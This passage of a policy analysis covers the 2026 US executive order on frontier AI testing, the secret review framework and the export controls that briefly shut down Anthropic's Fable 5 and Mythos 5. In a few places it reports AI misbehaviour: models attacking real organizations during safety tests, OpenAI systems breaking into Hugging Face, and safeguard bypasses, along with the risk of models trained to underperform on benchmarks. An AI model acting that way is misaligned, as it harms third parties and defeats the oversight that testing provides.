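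The plan also recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Commerce announced agreements for such tests in early 2026. Government testing was therefore already compatible with a light-touch policy before the June order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls that order a fundamental shift. This is a fair description of its tone, but in practice the order mostly added the classified threshold and the president's signature.

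### Mythos and the April meeting

The immediate reason for a frontier-model order was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear*. The company said the model was too dangerous for public release and initially gave it to roughly 50 organizations under Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool.

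This created two problems for an administration that wanted to leave developers alone. The first was that government networks and banks were exposed to a new kind of attack, which Anthropic's restraint could only delay. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that other developers will reach similar capabilities, and some won't restrict access. The second problem was that, in the meantime, a private company was deciding who could use a powerful hacking tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent understood that Anthropic was a private company, "but there is a role for government to play here", according to a source familiar with his thinking in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

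Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on April 17, about six weeks after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Both sides called the meeting productive. Anthropic said they had discussed cybersecurity, safety and America's lead in AI. The White House said they had discussed ways to collaborate, and that it would hold similar talks with other developers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that Trump, asked about the meeting, said "I have no idea". It also reported that the White House was moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, so the administration wanted to use the model as well as guard against it.

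Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives also urged the president to require testing of advanced models. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework with China, but that those talks had to wait until the administration had a domestic policy.

The resulting draft was mild. Most of it told the government to improve its own cyber defenses, which hardly anyone opposes. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The draft did not include any power to approve AI systems the way the FDA approves drugs.

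### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, while some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

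Most accounts give David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, a central role. Politico's report, *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, relies partly on a senior White House official, who said that Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week and that colleagues expected him to support it. On Wednesday night he began raising concerns that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. He called Trump the next morning without telling even his own staff, the official said, "and derailed it".

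The official was evidently annoyed with Sacks, but other reports spread the responsibility more widely. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk denied killing the order. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* passes on another explanation, that too few chief executives could come. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". These accounts are compatible. Sacks's call probably prompted the cancellation, but it may have worked only because Trump already disliked the order.

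### What changed in twelve days

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever because their models were only getting more powerful. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday, June 1. Trump approved the revised text that night and signed it privately the next day.

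The May draft, which Gizmodo published in full, is nearly identical to the final version. The draft let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the final version cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR. The other notable change added the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the drafters of the framework must consult.

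The shorter window is a real concession. A 90-day wait is longer than a product cycle, according to the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, so few companies would have been happy to volunteer for it. Sacks called the reduction a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who also credited Sacks with securing the voluntary framework and with pushing, alongside the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch, for the language against licensing. Both were already in the May draft, so he didn't win them by stopping the signing, though he may well have won them in earlier negotiations.

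Sacks also said everyone had agreed that the order would apply only to models with a large jump in cyber skill, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The order's text contains no such limit. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded in BGR's analysis that Sacks may have prevailed on delay but had lost the larger dispute.

### What the no-licensing clause does

The most disputed sentence in the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Section 3(c). It says that nothing in the section shall be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models.

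This clause is an instruction about how to interpret Section 3. If an agency told a developer that it needed approval before releasing a model, the agency couldn't cite Section 3 as its authority. But the developer would probably have won in court even without the clause. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order invokes no specific statute that could support such a demand.

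Under Section 5, the clause also doesn't impair the authority that agencies already have by law. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the clause doesn't address export controls, and considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. A developer could therefore need an export license for part of its business without anyone violating Section 3(c).

The order's clause on licensing may add little in court, but it can matter inside an administration because opponents of licensing can quote the president's words against any official who wants to go further than the order. Sacks overstated the clause when he said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* also goes too far in calling it an "explicit prohibition". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* is wrong to claim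 that the language does nothing.

### How orders fail

The most obvious weakness of an executive order is that the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's order, and his own June order could be revoked in January 2029. A successor could also keep the June order's classified benchmark and testing arrangements and use them more aggressively, which some critics of the order fear more. Policy can also become unstable under the same president. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the events of May left it dependent on whoever had last spoken to Trump, and that only Congress can provide stability.

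Deadlines are another weakness. Trump's January 2025 order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and the replacements came about ten days late, which did little harm. The June order set more demanding deadlines of July 2 for the first cyber-defense measures and August 1 for the benchmark and the voluntary framework. If an agency misses one, a developer can't use the order to sue, because Section 5 says the order creates no enforceable rights. The president can press or replace his officials, but he can't give them new money, and the order makes the work subject to the funds Congress has provided.

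The order sets no deadline for some important decisions. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that it doesn't say how quickly officials must decide whether a particular model is covered. A developer can't plan a release around a decision that may come at any time.

The hardest problem for companies is knowing whether they can refuse to take part. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* calls the same arrangement a de facto licensing requirement, because no frontier developer would dare refuse. Sanders is right that the text compels nothing, but in June 2026 developers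 had just watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic, in the company's view, for refusing its terms.

Just Security's article suggests that the largest companies may not mind. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, so the leading companies can help choose the rules and the trusted partners who get early access. This is close to the regulatory capture that Sacks, who helped soften the order, accused Anthropic of seeking.

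Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the order a mistake because it is a step toward model licensing, and because most researchers at AI companies lack the security clearances to learn what the threshold is. But he had also called the previous arrangement, in which officials settled access privately and case by case, "opaque and essentially lawless". Under that arrangement, the administration had already blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on April 30, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic widened access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to 200 on June 2, the day Trump signed the order. The April episode supports Chilson's cautious view that a written framework, even one with large gaps, may be better than the earlier informal control.

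## Testing a model before its release

President Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to work out how the government would examine a powerful model before its release. Testing then lets officials learn of a danger while the developer can still address it. It also gives them a chance to ask for a delay, so people who agree that the tests are useful still disagree about who should run them and under what rules.

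### The procedure in the June order

The White House order makes three officials responsible for building and updating the classified benchmark: the Treasury secretary, the NSA director, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They must consult several others, including the president's science adviser and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The NSA director decides which models count as covered.

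A developer starts the process by asking the government about a model it is still developing. Officials may share their assessment "as appropriate", so the developer has no right to see it. If the model is covered, the government then gets access to it for up to 30 days. The framework is supposed to include terms that protect trade secrets, guard the model against theft and limit how officials use it.

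Just Security notes that the order doesn't specify what the 30 days are for, although press reports suggest that officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. That could mean using the model to search for flaws in government and bank software, or attacking the model's own safeguards to see whether a criminal could get around them. Thirty days might be enough to test the safeguards but far too little to repair the software of thousands of banks.

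The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. Early access is worth money, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that it could create a favored tier of companies. The order sets no limit on how long this stage may last, so a developer that follows the procedure could wait well over 30 days before selling its model to everyone.

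The order doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. The benchmark measures skill, and a high score only means that the model is covered. Alarmed officials can ask the developer to delay the release, strengthen its safeguards or limit the model to trusted partners for longer. They can also coordinate repairs through the Treasury's clearinghouse. But if the developer refuses, they have to rely on another law, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed the order.

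### CAISI and the security agencies

The United States already had a civilian body that tested frontier models, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST in November 2023. NIST can't punish developers, so the institute needed their consent to test models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

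Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI still tests American models by agreement with their developers, and the Commerce Department announced further agreements in early 2026. It also evaluates Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it can do without permission because anyone can download them.

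Lutnick gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, while the June order puts the NSA in charge of the classified benchmark. This reverses the arrangement of November 2024, when the institute chaired a government task force on testing AI for national-security risks and the NSA was one of the agencies taking part. Now the NSA director decides, after the drafters have consulted Commerce, and the order doesn't name CAISI.

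There is a good case for having the NSA test models, because its staff attack and defend computer networks for a living and can build tests from secret knowledge of real attacks. But the NSA has its own use for a model that is good at breaking into systems, and it may get that model weeks before anyone else outside the developer. The terms of the framework determine whether it may use the model in its own operations during the review, and the public can't read them. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may not want to hand their models to an American signals-intelligence agency.

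The order leaves CAISI's agreements in place, so a developer might show the same model to CAISI for one set of tests and to the NSA for another.

### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million in initial funding. Congress set aside only about $10 million for its American counterpart the following year. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it can't compel a developer to hand over a model, because the British government hasn't passed the AI bill that might have given it that power. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still consider the British government's role in testing more institutionalized than the one the June order sets up.

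| | June 2026 framework | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to compel access | None | None | None |
| Main dangers tested | Cyber | Cyber, biological, chemical | The same, plus weak safeguards and loss of human control |
| Publication | Benchmark classified, framework secret | Some results | Many results |

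Publishing test results lets other developers and testers act on them. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests. A benchmark of cyber skill can measure whether a model is able to attack someone, but not whether it would do so without permission. The attacks are also a warning to governments that a badly contained test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

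The institute still depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. A developer that dislikes a report could refuse access next time, so the institute has a reason to be tactful, and outsiders can't easily tell what it has left out of its reports.

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The June framework could make joint testing harder, because American officials get access before any "other trusted partners". The British institute would have to wait even if it counts as a partner. If it doesn't, it might not see a covered model until the public does, too late for its findings to affect the release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and the UK didn't respond to Axios' questions. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions*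 (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as unknown to outsiders.

### What 30 days costs a developer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a rival overtakes the top-scoring model after a median of about 49 days. The table shows what a developer with a model ready to take the lead would lose by waiting for the government while its rivals carried on as usual. It compares the window in the June order, the one in the May draft, and the one that some in the industry wanted.

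| Length of review | Days left in the lead | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (industry request) | 35 | 29% |
| 30 days (June order) | 19 | 61% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 0 | 100% |

The actual loss could be smaller. A developer that spends 61 percent less time in first place doesn't lose 61 percent of its sales, since customers don't all switch whenever a new model tops a chart. A developer can also hand over the model while it finishes its own safety tests so that the two waits overlap, which is probably why David Sacks welcomed the 30-day window. But officials would then be testing an unfinished model, and late training or new tools could make the released version more capable.

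But seven weeks is a median, so half of all leads are shorter. A model that would have led for only 30 days would lose its whole lead. Time spent with trusted partners adds to the delay from the review.

How much a developer loses by waiting depends heavily on what the others do. If they all wait 30 days, the leader keeps its seven-week lead. Developers therefore lose fairly little under a voluntary scheme when everyone joins, but each has a reason to leave, especially just before an important launch. Officials can keep developers in by penalizing refusal, but then the scheme is no longer voluntary in any useful sense. Chinese developers will presumably stay out whatever American officials do.

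### A finished framework that the public can't read

Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official confirmed to CBS News only that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would follow (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

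At that meeting, on August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details. Nvidia's staff attended, and the group discussed open-source models. But the White House largely left the developers of such models out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller companies have to guess at rules that larger rivals have read and can plan their next releases around.

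Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, told Fortune that the secrecy was "baffling". More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter that Semafor obtained in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued four agencies on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

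The White House science office soon released 132 pages in response to the lawsuit, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News, or on October 13, when Conner listed the open questions. By then the administration had turned its attention to the Accord. CNA's account of the Super Intelligence Force's December 3 meeting with the Accord's signatories doesn't mention the testing framework.

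### How much to keep secret

The argument for classifying the test questions is strong. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review, or to do well and win defense customers. The questions might also describe real weaknesses that an enemy could use. The order therefore classifies the benchmarking process. It does not require officials either to publish the rest of the framework or to keep it secret.

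De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, and proposes publishing the threshold while keeping the review methods secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits on encryption key length and chip performance, so companies could work out their obligations without knowing how officials assessed the technology.

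The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read the length of an encryption key from a design, but a developer has to test a model to find out how good it is at hacking. To address this, De Mooy proposes a public screen based on computing power or known capabilities, so that developers would know when to expect a review. The screen would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but it would still help a small company that otherwise has no way to judge whether to expect a review.

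The deadlines, the terms of access and the rules for choosing partners are even easier to publish, since none of them would help anyone cheat on a test. Secrecy about partners is particularly hard to defend. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The article offers no evidence that officials have done this, but under the present rules outsiders would have trouble finding out.

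### Cyber skill or wider dangers

Testing only for cyber skills has some advantages. The danger is immediate, the NSA understands it, and officials can check whether a model has broken into a test system. A narrow test is also less likely to become a way of controlling what models say about politics.

The order's benchmark wouldn't catch a model that has modest hacking skills but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI, which works on biological risks, has no formal part in the decision. The benchmark also doesn't measure a model's tendency to ignore its instructions, which was part of the problem when OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face in July.

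OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a broader and more public approach, in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each level of capability. The proposal would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first level, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity figures.

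Outsiders could compare companies more easily if they all reported the same measure. But perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, depends on the text that testers choose and on how each model divides text into pieces, so the companies would need a common test. It's also an indirect measure of danger, since two models that predict text equally well can differ in their training and safeguards.

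Wider tests are harder to get right. Anthropic argued in a November 13 paper that tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first but answer it after a long conversation. Companies still do most of this testing themselves, so a government that wanted to cover every danger would have to hire many more staff or trust the developers' own results.

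### Voluntary or compulsory

Known gaps in the tests are a reason to be cautious about making release depend on them. A compulsory test could hold back harmless models and give the public false confidence in dangerous ones. A voluntary scheme lets officials and developers improve the tests first. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes roughly this view of the order. The order rules out licensing, but it also creates the benchmark that a workable compulsory scheme would need.

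Opponents of licensing fear the same benchmark for that reason. Levi and colleagues also think staying out might make it harder for a developer to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

A compulsory scheme could protect a developer better than an informal one. Congress could require published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal to a court. Under the current scheme, officials never have to refuse anything formally, so a developer may have no decision to challenge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would give Trump a clearer power than he has now, but it would also make any abuse of that power easier to see.

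### Signs of informal approval

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that testing has turned into approval. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress cites these events as proof of a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

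OpenAI clearly changed its plans because officials asked it to. It is less certain whether OpenAI could have refused. The delay lasted 12 days, about a quarter of a typical lead, and OpenAI may have thought good relations were worth the wait. "Green light" is also Axios's phrase, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI had agreed to wait for permission. Still, OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose the use of its newest products, so it had good reason to worry about refusing. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal-policy institute, had already suggested that the action against Anthropic might preview how the order would work.

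The GPT-5.6 episode took place before the framework was ready. De Mooy says there were no published criteria or defined timelines in those weeks, and companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The framework may have replaced that practice with proper rules or simply put it in writing. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models were already undergoing the secret review by September, but doesn't establish how much freedom their developers had.

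The clearest test of whether the scheme is voluntary would be a developer releasing a covered model over officials' objections. If the developer kept its contracts and faced no new restrictions, the scheme would look voluntary. But if companies keep announcing that they are waiting for the government, and none ever releases a model without its agreement, they are in practice asking for approval, whatever Section 3(c) says about licensing.

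## Restricting a model that is already released

Testing a model before release lets officials ask for changes before anyone depends on it, while restricting it after release takes it away from people who already use it. The Commerce Department did this on June 12, 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order promising voluntary review.

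### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release.

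Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week. Its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback, so it's unclear who started the conversation. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

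Senior officials met on Friday morning and asked for Amodei around noon. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, weren't persuaded. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

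The export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10. That night Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realizing that the letter effectively meant a shutdown. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### How an export control reached users in the United States

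Under the "deemed export" rule in American export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons under these rules, but people on temporary work visas usually are. The directive therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff.

The Commerce Department can control one company's exports immediately and privately by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a license. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Lutnick required a license before Anthropic could provide the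 models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

In principle, then, Anthropic could apply for licenses and keep serving Americans. But it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since many foreign nationals live in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that people also reach Claude through their employers' software. So Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

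It's doubtful whether the law allows this restriction. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to use that regulation against every foreign national in the world.

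It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The model's weights are clearly technology, but users never receive them. They send prompts to a server and get answers back. The Harvard essay notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's skill by collecting enough of its answers, or that some answers are controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework plausible on its face. It also notes that the House passed a bill in January to cover foreign remote access, because export controls hadn't traditionally done so.

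No court settled the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### A refused safety request or an unjustified recall

The administration saw Anthropic as preaching safety and then refusing a safety request. David Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the safeguards could fail, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He accused the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Los Angeles Times' *Trump's feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up* quotes him as saying the administration was "frankly bewildered". A source familiar with the government's thinking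 told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix or pause the model.

Anthropic's own warnings support this view. The company had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same model with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards failed broadly, anyone could have used it to attack a bank. Officials had little time to find out how broad the weakness was, and a pause of a few days would have done much less harm than a successful attack. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous.

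Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that principle but said that Commerce hadn't followed a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It also said that the software flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

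The company also suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrow bypass. It said that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders can't compare them with the NSA's assessment, but they are still good evidence that Amazon's examples didn't require Mythos-level skill. They don't rule out that the same bypass would have worked on harder tasks, as officials had reason to fear.

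Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories by the next day, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later reported more than 100. The signatories argued that the bypass had only enabled the kind of code review that defenders need, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

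That last claim is awkward for Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 can do this work more effectively than any other model. If the signatories are right, officials overreacted to a danger that Anthropic itself had advertised.

Some observers suspected that the restriction was revenge for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion when he wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His post shows hostility at the Pentagon, but Amazon's warning gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act.

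### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by that Sunday, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts summarized by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists think this is currently impossible.

Co-founder Tom Brown then took a larger part in the talks. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction, though a source told Axios that he had never stepped aside. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily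 strong". Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were better than other companies' but still not good enough for Fable.

Lutnick restored access in two steps.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Allowed for listed organizations |
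| June 30 | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Back for a set of US organizations, with wider access still under discussion |

The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable for slightly longer. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for organizations named in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access.

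The dispute was over one weakness, but it ended with promises about models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. In the letter of June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. In its own list of commitments, published the same day, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

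### GPT-5.6 and the lists of approved partners

The order against Anthropic soon mattered to its competitors. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved OpenAI's partners one by one for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which began on June 26. OpenAI objected that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). But it complied, and Commerce didn't need to send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

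The government's influence outlasted that preview. On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had previously made those decisions themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed. Anthropic's account gives the sources some support. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners.

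The AI industry had donated heavily to Trump in the hope that he would leave AI alone, but by late June its executives wanted a formal framework, according to the Politico report that Constantin describes. The change is understandable, because President Biden's order had made companies file reports, which cost money but let them plan, whereas the June directive took a product off the market within hours. Investors were uneasy too. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that anything more than a temporary interruption would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

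Five Democratic senators worried that customers would turn to Chinese models that the U.S. government couldn't shut off. In an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they noted that one Chinese lab's stock price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The increase is better evidence of what investors expected than of whether customers switched.

### Questions to answer before the next order

Two Republicans and two Democrats sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their questions and the senators' requests mostly concern the evidence for an order, the models officials used for comparison, the procedure, and how a restricted model can become available again.

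**What is the evidence, and would the order reduce that danger?** The reasons the government gave in June required different remedies. If the problem was a weak safeguard, Anthropic needed to strengthen it, and users' nationality was irrelevant. An American criminal could have kept using Fable under the terms of the letter. The order dealt with that danger only because Anthropic couldn't comply without a complete shutdown.

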